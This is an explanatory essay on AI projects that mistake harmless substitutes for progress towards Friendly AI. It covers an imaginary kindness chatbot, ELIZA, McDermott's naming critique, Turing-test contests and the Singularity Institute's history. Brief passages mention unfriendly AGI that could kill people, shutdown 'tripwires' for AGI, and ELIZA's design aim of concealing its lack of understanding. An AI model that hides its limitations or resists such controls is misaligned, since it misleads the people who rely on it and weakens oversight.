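# When an AI project builds the wrong thing: sincere failures that look like progress, and how outsiders can spot them

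## The worry, and what counts as building the wrong thing

An AI project can fail without its members noticing. A team may work hard for years and report milestones, yet build a different system from the one it intended and mistake it for the original goal or a large step towards it. Nobody is lying, and the system may work well. Critics raised this worry about the early attempt to build Friendly AI. The usual example is a team that tries to create a benevolent superhuman AI and produces a chatbot.

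Friendly AI is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very powerful AI whose goals are, and stay, good for humanity. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined it by behaviour, as a system that benefits people and does not harm them, however far it advances beyond the human level. Building one would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit, set out to do this. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still described the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own.

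Such a team can end up in one of four places:

- It builds the intended system, meaning the one its founders said they would build, in the form they stated before the work began.
- It builds a very powerful AI with the wrong goals.
- It builds nothing that works.
- It builds something that works but is not the intended system.

A powerful AI with the wrong goals also "works" and is also not what anybody wanted, so the last case includes only systems too weak to do catastrophic harm. Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* distinguished philosophical failure, where the builders aim at the wrong target, from technical failure, where the system does not work as they assumed. Either mistake can end in catastrophe or in a harmless curiosity, depending on how capable the system is.

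Yudkowsky and his critics mostly argued about catastrophic failures rather than harmless ones, because a catastrophe could kill everyone. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004, wrote in the discussion under his *Relitigating the race to build Friendly AI* (2025) that it was lucky Yudkowsky's ideas "fell wide of the mark", because if they had almost worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

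Even when the wrong thing is harmless, donors lose their money and researchers lose years they could have spent on something else. Misplaced confidence is probably worse than either loss. In a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the danger lies in mistakenly believing that an AI will be friendly, and that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, provided that you know you don't know. A team that builds a harmless wrong thing and calls it progress on friendliness spreads this kind of mistaken belief. Other people may then decide that the problem is under control and stop working on it, or may apply the same methods to a much stronger system.

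### Three tests for substitution

Substitution means building something other than the intended system while counting the work as progress towards it. To show that this has happened, an outsider needs to know what goal the team stated at the start, what it then built, and whether it reported that work as progress towards the goal.

The date of the goal matters because people restate their goals as they go, and the new version is usually closer to what they have managed to do. The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, says in its own short history that its founding aim in 2000 was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. By June 2001 it was publishing a book-length design for a benevolent one. Careful work on safety looks like a detour if we judge it by the 2000 aim, even though it was central to the aim of 2001.

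A description of what the team built should say what it does, in words that someone outside the project would accept, because the team's own name for it often implies the claim in dispute. The evidence of how the team reports its work is in its papers, talks and appeals for funds. A team pursuing AGI that sells a translation program to pay for its research has not substituted the program for its goal, so long as it treats the program as a source of income. If it starts to present each new language as a step towards AGI, it needs to argue why translation leads there.

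Fraud can also meet all three tests, because a swindler states a goal, builds something else and reports progress. Unlike a sincere team, the swindler knows that the work doesn't match the goal. Outsiders can't tell from the reports what the people who wrote them knew, so they can use the tests to find a mismatch but not to judge whether anyone was sincere.

An announced change of plan is easier to recognise. In notes of an interview for the charity evaluator GiveWell, Karnofsky (2011) recorded the institute's staff explaining that Yudkowsky had been creating a new programming language, Flare, but later decided that it was the wrong problem to solve. Nobody continued to count Flare as a milestone. But even an announced change is still substitution if the team adopts an easier goal and presents its earlier achievements as if they had always been progress towards the harder one.

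A project can also reach an honest dead end, where a team tries an approach, finds that it does not lead to the intended system, and says so. MIRI now writes on the same history page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", and that the problem of alignment (making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend) is not on track to be solved in time. Even a reader who finds that verdict too gloomy, or the original plan foolish, can grant that MIRI is not passing off its work as success.

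Very able people can still be unfit for a task that nobody has ever done, and this is the useful sense of "incompetent" when critics apply the word to a Friendly AI team. A contributor to the thread *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* (SIAI was the institute's old abbreviation) asked how talented a team would have to be for its attempt to build Friendly AI to do more good than harm, and doubted that even a world-class team would be talented enough. The possible harms they listed included a philosophical, theoretical or programming error that turned the would-be Friendly AI into an unfriendly one.

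Wei Dai gave a reason for such doubts in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). MIRI's plan needed correct answers to many different philosophical problems, so he took past attempts to solve philosophical problems as the reference class. That record is poor even though clever people have always worked on philosophy, and judged by it, a team is very unlikely to have complete and fully correct solutions to all of the problems. The argument is weaker against a project that needs fewer such answers. He also invited readers to suggest what might justify a future team in thinking itself an exception.

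### Wei Dai's question

*How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (Wei Dai, 2012) came out of a dispute about whether to try building Friendly AI at all. Even if the best current estimate is that trying raises the risk of disaster, a defender can answer that the estimate may be wrong, and that somebody should investigate seriously before giving up. Wei Dai found this reasonable, except that the investigation is itself risky if the investigators are not fully rational.

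He described how it could go wrong. The team may be overconfident and overrate both the feasibility and the safety of its design. It may fall for the sunk cost fallacy and be unwilling to abandon the large body of theory it developed to study feasibility. Members may grow attached to their status and identity as the people who build Friendly AI. If most of the team concludes that it should give up, those who disagree may leave with the dangerous knowledge and start their own AGI projects.

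He was concerned with powerful AI that has the wrong goals, and did not discuss a harmless substitute. But overconfidence, sunk costs and attachment affect a team's judgement of its own work whether or not the system is powerful. A team with a weak, harmless system has the same motives for calling it a step forward, and may believe this for longer because nothing goes wrong badly enough to change its mind.

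The replies suggested choosing better people or using better procedures. Choosing better people is difficult because, as one commenter pointed out, those who understand Friendly AI deeply are also those most likely to be attached to being Friendly AI researchers. Most of the concrete proposals were about procedure. One commenter cited a team writing software for NASA, whose testers have a half-hostile relationship with its programmers. Another suggested splitting the researchers into two groups, one to prove that a design is feasible and the other to prove that it isn't. A more ambitious model came from cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs and attack one another's.

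The case for independent teams has some simple mathematics behind it, which a commenter illustrated with proofreading. Two proofreaders read the same book separately. Say that both catch 20 of the same errors, the first catches 10 that the second missed, and the second catches 4 that the first missed. The second reader therefore caught 20 of the first reader's 30, or two thirds. If that rate also holds for the errors that the first reader missed, then the 4 are two thirds of a total of 6, and about 2 errors have escaped both. In general the estimate is

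errors missed by both ≈ (found only by the first × found only by the second) ÷ found by both.

The formula assumes that the readers' mistakes are independent. In a 1997 paper on running several versions of a program side by side, Hatton noted that programmers tend to make certain kinds of mistake in common, though he still judged several versions better than one. If two groups of readers came from one small circle, with the same teachers and favourite theories, the formula would give too low a number, and the number would be lowest where they shared a blind spot.

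Someone at MIRI replied that the institute was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team and hoped the matter would become clearer with time. Wei Dai thought it was already urgent. Every sensible safeguard in the thread would double the resources required or multiply them several times, and would slow the careful team relative to people who did not care about friendliness. A small team in a hurry is therefore most tempted to skip the obvious protections against self-deception.

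### Why AI projects are prone to it

Any long project risks self-deception, and AI adds a goal that nobody has clearly defined. Bender (2026), a critic of the field, complains that people still apply the term "artificial intelligence" to unrelated technologies without defining it precisely. Friendliness is even harder to specify. Yudkowsky admitted in 2001 that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviours counted as friendly, partly because one would picture an AI that runs a city's traffic and another an AI that runs the solar system.

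He did not think the disagreement was hopeless, because some of it disappears once you specify the AI's job and some depends on facts. He imagined a planet whose political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would use whichever side causes fewer. Yet several pages later he conceded that he had still not said what friendly behaviour consists of, and that his usual short summary made sense to humans but would not to an early AI. That may be a fair place to begin research, but it leaves a team without a written specification that an outsider could compare with the finished product. Some also doubted that the goal was well defined. In a 2011 call that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) wrote up, Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply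 to what actually happened.

Partial success is hard to recognise too. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter compares a civil engineer, who can state that a bridge will carry vehicles of up to 30 tons and explain why, with an alchemist who promised to turn lead into gold. The alchemist could not say how much lead would make how much gold, or by what mechanism, so he could not tell whether an experiment had brought him closer. Yudkowsky thought AI researchers had too often been in the alchemist's position, and had found it mysteriously easy to form wrong beliefs about what a design accomplished. His 2001 design rules for Friendly AI also exclude any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because such a method may work very well in the short term and fail completely later. If that is right, good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence that a team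 is halfway to building a strong one that behaves well.

A team in this position still has to show something to its funders and to itself, so it tends to use a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the goal, such as papers published, facts entered in a database, or a test score. Proxies are unavoidable and often harmless, but they mislead when the count can keep rising while the goal gets no nearer. The social pressure to have one can be strong. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described AGI conferences where researchers were expected to bring working code, or at least a start-up that would write some once it had money. Everyone understood that the code didn't think like a human, "but at least it's code". Anyone who admitted to not being ready to write code lost standing, so a researcher did better to bring an irrelevant program than to admit having none.

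The corrective is a feedback loop, a regular test against the world that can reveal when a project is wrong. Bridge builders have one, since bridges carry traffic every day and sometimes fall down. In *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, a critic objected that the institute had none, and that arguments can be perfectly consistent and still amount to fiction if their premises are never tested against evidence. Karnofsky similarly asked the institute to hold itself accountable to something besides its own intuitions. The difficulty extends to the rest of the field. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a later essay, warns that it could be hard to know whether researchers have reduced the risk from AI.

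A mathematical proof can be checked without building anything dangerous, but it can still rest on a false assumption. In 2025 Wei Dai illustrated this by looking again at cryptography. Researchers there have published proofs that a scheme was secure, seen it widely deployed, and learned years later that it was not, because the proof, though valid, had assumed something false about what an attacker could do. One respondent thought this argument proved too much, because experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, within stated limits, and the fact that many people fool themselves does not show that nobody can know. The two disagreed less than it seemed, since both wanted a very high standard of scrutiny. Wei Dai doubted that a small team working fast and in secret could ever supply it, when cryptography's entire research community, with every incentive to find the flaws, had still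 taken years.

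## A chatbot in place of a friendly AI

In the standard example, a small, imaginary team wants to build a Friendly AI. They reason that a friendly machine will have to treat people kindly, and kindness looks like something they can start on at once, so they write a program that holds kind conversations. Everything they report over the next few years could be true.

In the first year the programmers build a program that prints gentle replies to typed messages. When someone types that she has failed an exam, the program prints "I'm sorry. What would help?" Strangers soon use it for twenty minutes at a time. The programmers spend the second year reading transcripts and rewriting the replies that hurt or annoyed people, and complaints fall from one conversation in ten to one in a hundred.

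By the third year the team wants a number to show its donors. It writes a kindness test of 500 messages from lonely, angry or grieving people, and asks volunteers to mark the program's replies. The score climbs from 60 per cent to 95. In the fourth year the team adds messages from hostile users, who swear at the program or try to get it to insult somebody, and works on the program until the score is back at 95. In its annual report, the team announces that the program stays kind under pressure and that the remaining task is to make it more intelligent.

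Friendliness depends on a system's goals, and the chatbot has none, because nothing in its code represents a state of the world for it to bring about. It does not plan, so the team does not find out whether it would reject a plan that gets results at somebody's expense. Only the programmers change the code, so they don't learn whether good goals would survive in a system that rewrites itself. Another ten years of better replies would not answer either question. An auditor could still find no mistake in the team's account of its progress, since the program is new, its replies have improved, and lonely people may be glad of it.

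The kindness test can't fill the gap, and a little probability shows why. Suppose we want to know whether the team's methods would make a powerful AI friendly. After the program passes a test,

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of passing if the methods are sound) ÷ (chance of passing if they are not).

The volunteers score only the sentences that the program prints. A program that prints kind sentences will pass whether or not the team's methods would work on a system with goals, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Scoring more messages would measure the sentences more reliably but wouldn't change the fraction. To learn something about friendliness, the team would need a test that unsound methods would probably fail, which would require building a system that can pursue goals.

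The team's one decent defence is that any Friendly AI will need to know what people find kind, and the marked replies record that. If so, the record is worth more than the chatbot, and the team should explain how a later system will turn it into a goal.

### How ELIZA answered

The team will also have letters from users who feel that the program understands them. Those letters are weaker evidence than they seem, because people said much the same about a very simple program in the 1960s. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that answered typed sentences roughly as some psychotherapists do, by turning the patient's remarks back into questions. ELIZA worked from a script, a list of keywords with a set of rules for each. Here is what it did with the sentence "You are very helpful":

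1. It scanned the sentence from left to right and looked up each word in its list of keywords. Only "you" was on the list. During the scan it also swapped "you" for "I", which turned the sentence into "I are very helpful".
2. It tried the first decomposition rule for that keyword, which is a template for splitting a sentence into parts. The template was (0 I remind you of 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The sentence did not fit.
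3. It tried the next template, (0 I are 0), which did fit. This gave four parts: an empty one, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. It took a reassembly rule belonging to that template, (What makes you think I am 4), and put the fourth part in place of the number. Then it printed "What makes you think I am very helpful".

It also kept count of which reassembly rule it had used, so the next sentence of the same form would get a different reply. None of these steps used the meaning of "very helpful". If the user had typed "You are very cruel", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I am very cruel". The largest keyword list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 words.

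A few refinements made the conversation look cleverer. Keywords had ranks, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the word "everybody" could outrank "I" and produce "Who in particular are you thinking of". When the program found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had said earlier. Near the end of the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend who made the user come. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but it was a stored, reworded copy of an earlier sentence beginning "my boyfriend", printed because "Bullies" contained no keyword.

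The published conversation with ELIZA was real. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how researchers found the original code in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running after 60 years. With the 1966 script, the program reproduced the conversation except in two places.

Weizenbaum chose a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. If you tell a therapist you went for a long boat ride and the therapist replies, "Tell me about boats", you assume the therapist has a reason for asking. You supply the insight and background knowledge and credit them to the therapist.

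According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, many of his users grew attached to the program and confided in it, even after he had explained how it worked. His secretary had watched him build it over many months, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could use it alone. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies read like a person's became known as the ELIZA effect.

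These are anecdotes, and they mix two kinds of user. Communications of the ACM's *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* separates people who believed they were dealing with a person from people who knew it was a machine and wanted to consult it anyway. The second group may not have been mistaken, since people also confide in diaries. In both cases, a user's sense of being understood is weak evidence of what is inside the program.

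Weizenbaum had a stricter standard. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, not whether they can keep a conversation going. ELIZA threw away nearly everything that people typed. He added that one of its main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding, whereas a program meant to learn from people would have to show them where it had misunderstood, so that they could correct it.

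Each year, the imaginary team removed the clumsy replies that gave the program away. The team was getting better at hiding what the program lacked, which made the transcripts less useful for finding those gaps.

Weizenbaum did not make the team's mistake, because he set out to study an illusion and built a program that produced one. Drawing on the 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript, Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for research into how people and machines converse and misinterpret each other. In Shrager's account, ELIZA's accidental fame as a chatbot obscured this purpose. Weizenbaum was already interested in such illusions in 1962, when his first paper described a simple strategy for the board game gomoku. He cared less about the strategy than about the illusion of spontaneity it created.

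### McDermott's renaming test

Users see only a chatbot's replies. Programmers can also read its code, but the names in it may mislead them. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made fun of such misleading names and two other bad habits of his field in a short paper, *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), and admitted to all three himself.

A wishful mnemonic, in McDermott's sense, is a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The researcher is assuming something they have yet to show, and McDermott thought the name would mislead the researcher most. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

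The same thing happens with data. Some programs of the time recorded that happiness is a state of mind by linking two labels, in the form IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). In *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky repeats McDermott's point that the statement looks much more doubtful when STATE-OF-MIND is replaced with G1073. Yudkowsky adds that HAPPINESS, too, contains nothing but a suggestive English name. Whole programs had such names too. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* quotes McDermott's complaint that the name of this well-known puzzle-solving program caused needless excitement. He would have named it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher.

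Suppose the kindness team has a routine called EMPATHY that looks for any of 300 sad words and prints one of 40 sympathetic sentences. If the team renamed it G0041 and described only what it does, few donors would take it for a component of a Friendly AI. The renaming would remove only the credit that came from the name, and wouldn't prove the routine useless. A routine that sorts lists, for example, would still sort them under any name, and anyone could watch it do so.

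Mitchell thinks that shorthand names for what programs do mislead the public and can also influence experts' thinking about their systems without their noticing. She considers the defence that programmers need readable names and know they are shorthand, and she grants that scientists at IBM, for instance, know that their Watson program does not read as humans do. She has the same worry about the names of tests. By 2021 programs had outscored people on benchmarks such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and newspapers reported that machines were better than humans at reading. Mitchell replied that the benchmarks covered only narrow versions of the skills they were named after, and that programs could do well on many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The name "kindness test" can mislead in the same way, because a score of 95 per cent measures only how volunteers marked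 the replies to 500 messages.

McDermott also mocked the belief that the hard problems would go away if only the parts of a program could communicate in natural language. Paine (2009), summarizing McDermott's paper for programmers in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, suspected that far fewer people believed this by then. A chatbot team can still make a similar mistake, because its program is fluent from the start, so goals and planning can look like things to add later.

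Paine most enjoyed the part about programs that exist only in reports. A researcher writes version I of a program, identifies its shortcomings, and then acts as if they had written version II. McDermott titled the section "Only a Preliminary Version of the Program was Actually Implemented", the admission that identifies such reports. The habit inhibits further research, presumably because other people think the work is already done and nobody gets credit for doing it again.

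The kindness team could easily make this mistake in its fifth year. It knows that the chatbot has no goals, so it publishes a design for the next version, in which a planner weighs the consequences of each reply and a supervisor protects the system's goals whenever it changes its own code. The design names the missing parts and shows them in a diagram, but the only program that runs is still the chatbot from year four.

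McDermott did not think people who did this were frauds. At the end of the paper, he wrote that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls of a difficult field, and that a close look at other fields would turn up faults just as bad.

### First steps and tall trees

If someone points out that the chatbot has no goals, the team will probably answer that it is a first step. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI research, thought this answer was often a fallacy, and borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. As Mitchell recounts it, the fallacy is to assume that researchers have been inching along a continuum towards AI since their earliest programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards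 landing on the moon. Climbing a 100-metre tree does bring the monkey closer, but only by about one four-millionth of the distance, and climbing can't take it any further.

The natural reply is that every project has to begin with first steps. The engineers who reached the moon started with small rockets that fell back to earth. Seymour Papert, who worked on AI at MIT, argued along related lines in a long and angry rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Dreyfus had said that the field was stagnating, and Papert asked how he was measuring progress. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, but the people developing supersonic airliners in the 1960s each worked on a specialised problem and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An observer who counted only finished machines would mistake a maturing field for a stagnant one. Papert also complained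 that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all possible computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do.

Papert was right about much of this, and people who call a system a "first step" are sometimes correct. Programs went on to beat the best human chess players. Mitchell's 2021 list of overpraised first steps includes OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, whose successors became today's assistants, which do far more than converse.

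Building a small rocket is better evidence of progress toward the moon than climbing a tall tree because the builders can give a credible account of the later steps. Rocket engineers could say what speed a moon flight required, what speed they had reached, and how they expected to make up the difference. A team that calls its chatbot a first step toward friendly AI should be able to tell its donors which part of the finished system the chatbot will become and what result would persuade the team that this approach won't work. If the team would have to discard the whole chatbot when it began work on the system's goals, the chatbot was not a first step.

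### What the conversation contests measured

The team could enter its program in a public contest instead of judging the program itself. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if judges could not tell a machine from a person in free conversation, the machine should count as intelligent. In 1991 the theatre equipment manufacturer Hugh Loebner began funding an annual prize based on this idea. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, where Shieber was a referee.

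The organisers knew that no program of the day could pass Turing's test, so they made it easier. Each program or person discussed a single topic, and the judges had to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Each of the ten judges talked to six programs and two people, for about seven minutes apiece. The judges ranked all eight from least to most human-like, then drew a line where they thought the humans began.

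Five of the ten judges judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". It mostly repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns changed, much as ELIZA had done, or printed unrelated remarks. A judge who expected whimsy could take nonsense for a joke. Shieber counted three judges who took one of the humans, a Shakespeare enthusiast, for a computer. At least one of them thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare.

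The rules explain some of the errors. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were human, and equipment trouble had reduced the humans to exactly two, so any judge who marked a human as a computer also had to mark a computer as human. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could have forced only two of the mistakes, and that three of the five judges who mistook Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above at least one real person.

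Shieber thought the problem was more basic than the rules. He argued that a prize is useful when it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond current technology. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, met both conditions, and a team won it in 1977. He then imagined a prize, founded in 1492 and awarded every year, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so later competitors build bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces that there has been little progress in human flight.

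Epstein had said much the same about the 25 years since ELIZA. Shieber disagreed, because the science had advanced in ways that a yearly conversation contest could not measure. He noticed the same drift in more serious competitions between language-processing systems, where entrants had moved towards less sophisticated methods tuned to the task. A flat score is therefore poor evidence that a field is standing still, and a rising score may only reflect methods tuned to the test. A team with nothing to show can abuse this argument by claiming that its progress is invisible, so it still needs to produce some result that others can examine.

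Weintraub's choice of topic was an old trick. Shieber named it after PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of real patients did no better than chance at picking out the program, since evasive and irrelevant answers are typical of paranoia. Weizenbaum replied with a parody model of a patient who never responds, which would need only a typewriter and no computer. Later contestants used the trick too. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 Loebner winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The prize went every year to the most human-like entrant, but *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) noted that no program had yet passed the full test.

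The best-known result of this kind came from a separate event in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because 33 per cent of the judges took it for a human after five-minute conversations. Turing had predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes, and the organisers treated his forecast as a pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. The result therefore depended on how well the persona excused the program's failings as much as on what the program could do. A chatbot that poses as a kind listener has a similar excuse, because people do not expect someone who is comforting them to know very much.

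### A real chatbot for Friendly AI

The Lifeboat Foundation's *Interactive Friendly AI* somewhat resembles the imaginary project. The foundation, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, launched it in response to warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others, and put a prototype chatbot online. Visitors were advised to spell accurately and type one sentence at a time. The foundation reasoned that most Friendly AI research produced only papers, which did not attract the public, while far more money went into other AI. It thought a program people could talk to might win interest and support, and might also help develop algorithms for later Friendly AI efforts.

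Part of the project's purpose is education. The foundation wants a chatbot that explains the risks and benefits of AI, discusses approaches to them and corrects misconceptions. A chatbot suits that purpose, and the project achieves it if visitors come away better informed.

The foundation also wants to strengthen research into making an AI friendly, but the chatbot might become a substitute for that goal. To its credit, the foundation does not present the prototype as an achievement in friendliness. It calls the task complicated, expects to need many different AI engines, and plans to let visitors switch them on and off to compare approaches. It also invites contributions from scientists who work on goal-directed agency, autonomous decision-making and self-modification, which the kindness team did not work on. An outsider can check later whether the project has added any engines with these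 capabilities.

The foundation's plan for getting from conversation to friendliness is doubtful. Its key goals are to develop empathy and to build datasets demonstrating that a peaceful, cooperative world is better than a violent one. It hopes that more advanced programs could use the resulting algorithms. McDermott's renaming test applies to "empathy" here as much as it did in the imaginary code. The datasets raise a harder problem, because a program could store all the arguments for peace and repeat them fluently without having peace as a goal. The foundation does not explain how a later program would acquire that goal.

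## The Singularity Institute and its outside evaluators

The Singularity Institute started with a programming language. Yudkowsky had explained why in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which he began before the institute existed and revised until 2001. He used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence through technology. He planned to get there with a "seed AI", a program that would start out less capable than a person and repeatedly redesign itself to become more intelligent, using each gain to make the next redesign. He set a deadline of 2010, and preferred 2005, because he thought that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and that the AI had to arrive first.

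In the first version of the plan, volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, which would first be used to help programmers find bugs. Companies would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow up around it, as one had around Linux, and supply programmers and computing power for the seed AI. After the institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note that much of this was obsolete. A private team would now design the seed AI in three stages, with no open-source effort and perhaps no industry, because he believed he understood the problem better and might need fewer resources. The change shortened the plan, but it also removed the paying customers, who would have found out fairly soon whether the AI could debug a program.

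The institute kept the language, Flare, when its plan changed. It launched Flare in July 2001 with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge, as KurzweilAI reported in *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001). On its project page, the Singularity Institute (2001) called Flare the first "annotative" language. Programs, their data and ideally the state of a running program would all be in XML, a text format that nests labelled items inside one another. A programmer can attach a new item to an old one without breaking it. The institute wanted this for AI because Flare programs could easily modify other Flare programs, so an AI could change its own source code without its makers having to become compiler experts.

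The institute gave *Goals of Flare* (2001) a foreword headed "Earth needs Flare", and expected the programming language to solve problems that no other language realistically could. At the launch the team was still working on the specification and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. It thought work on the AI would probably begin before Flare was ready, in which case it would make do with Python for the prototype.

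When Yudkowsky dropped Flare, the institute gave up a project that could easily have passed for progress towards AI. The language could have had users and numbered releases, and the institute could have presented each release as a step towards the seed AI. In Karnofsky's notes from ten years later, the staff still mention Flare as something that could have been impressive.

### Six years without updating

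The institute had Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI, but no program. By late 2002 he had lost faith in the ideas he had started from. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls asking what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done if somebody had built it. He concluded that, so far as the proposal was coherent enough to give an answer, the AI would have killed people, including him. He also realised that he had avoided any real change to his plans for six years while his unspoken doubts accumulated.

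He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, acknowledging the risk of a fundamental mistake and giving reasons for accepting it. But he had never felt that the mistake could really happen. By 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI and still did not stop, partly because he did not want to be someone who wasn't ready to start coding. A founder can evidently write a book about a risk without changing his plans because of it.

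He credits his change of mind to his own insight into how optimisation works, and no experiment or outside critic prompted it. Without that insight, he might have carried on for years. He is telling the story from memory and dates his training as a rationalist from that moment, so his account may be neater than the events were. One reader asked how far such gross failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Another doubted the new plan to solve friendliness first and build the AGI afterwards. This reader thought that without a concrete design to work on, the institute would probably miss important things, and that somebody else would have built a powerful AGI by the time it finished. A third wrote, less politely, that people who never produce anything others can evaluate are safe from public embarrassment.

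Yudkowsky's new rule was not to proceed with building AGI until he positively knew that doing so was safe. The rule makes sense if AGI is as dangerous as he believed, but it also indefinitely postponed the only product by which outsiders might have judged the institute.

### The request for something impressive

By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year and was not building an AI. It had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky's notes of the GiveWell interview describe how it used the money. Yudkowsky was turning his essays on rationality into two books, and other researchers were trying to publish academic papers. Visiting fellows received room and board while they worked on subjects such as how to model friendliness, or what the apparent absence of aliens implies about humanity's chances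 of colonising the stars. The Singularity Summit, a public conference, made a small profit. The work closest to the original goal was on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and on how a system could keep the same overall goal while repeatedly modifying its own source code. The staff still meant to build a Friendly AI once they had the groundwork and the right team, which they expected to cost several million dollars a year.

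Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence, but he doubted the team. He saw few accomplishments he would call "impressive", meaning things that many people have tried to do and few have managed. He reasoned that people with rare insight and ability should be able to produce patents, publications or inventions that somebody would buy. He suggested that the team develop and market innovations in harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation, which would bring in money and prestige and put the team to a severe test.

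The staff agreed about publications and prestigious affiliations, and they mentioned a plan to gather experts to sort out the confused research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to demonstrate competence. They disagreed about products because the institute existed to get a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one, and releasing knowledge generally useful for building AGI could work directly against that goal.

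This reply has more support now than it had at the time. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, in 2017 as a method of machine translation, one of the areas Karnofsky considered benign. An institute with a real insight into translation might well have had an insight into AGI. But the reply also meant that a funder could learn nothing from the lack of products, since a group with dangerous discoveries and a group with none would publish equally little. The institute had not always been so careful, either. Ten years earlier it had offered Flare under an open-source licence and advertised it as a tool that would let an AI modify its own code.

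Both sides rejected the argument that the stakes were so high that even a minute chance of success justified a donation. The institute's staff said that other people might make that argument on their behalf, but that they did not make it themselves. The two sides still had to settle how good the team and its approach were.

### A terminal illness and a bomb

The staff had named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor, as one of their most impressive supporters. Karnofsky spoke to him in May, with Dario Amodei also on the line. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of the institute's research. He thought the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. He hoped it would now build tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AGI if its behaviour strayed from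 what people expected.

Karnofsky said this was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet, or even before the computer. Tallinn granted the point but said he was not treating it as an ordinary technological challenge. He saw a double-digit probability that an AGI disaster would kill us, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather try something too early than do nothing. He used the same analogy to answer the request for commercial by-products, saying that nobody insists a cure for a fatal disease also have another use.

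The analogy is a good argument for urgency, but a dying patient still has to choose between doctors, and a serious disease gives the patient more reason to ask for evidence of competence. Karnofsky wanted by-products as that evidence. Tallinn could offer only his own judgement. He had programmed computers for most of his life, and he vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the right problems.

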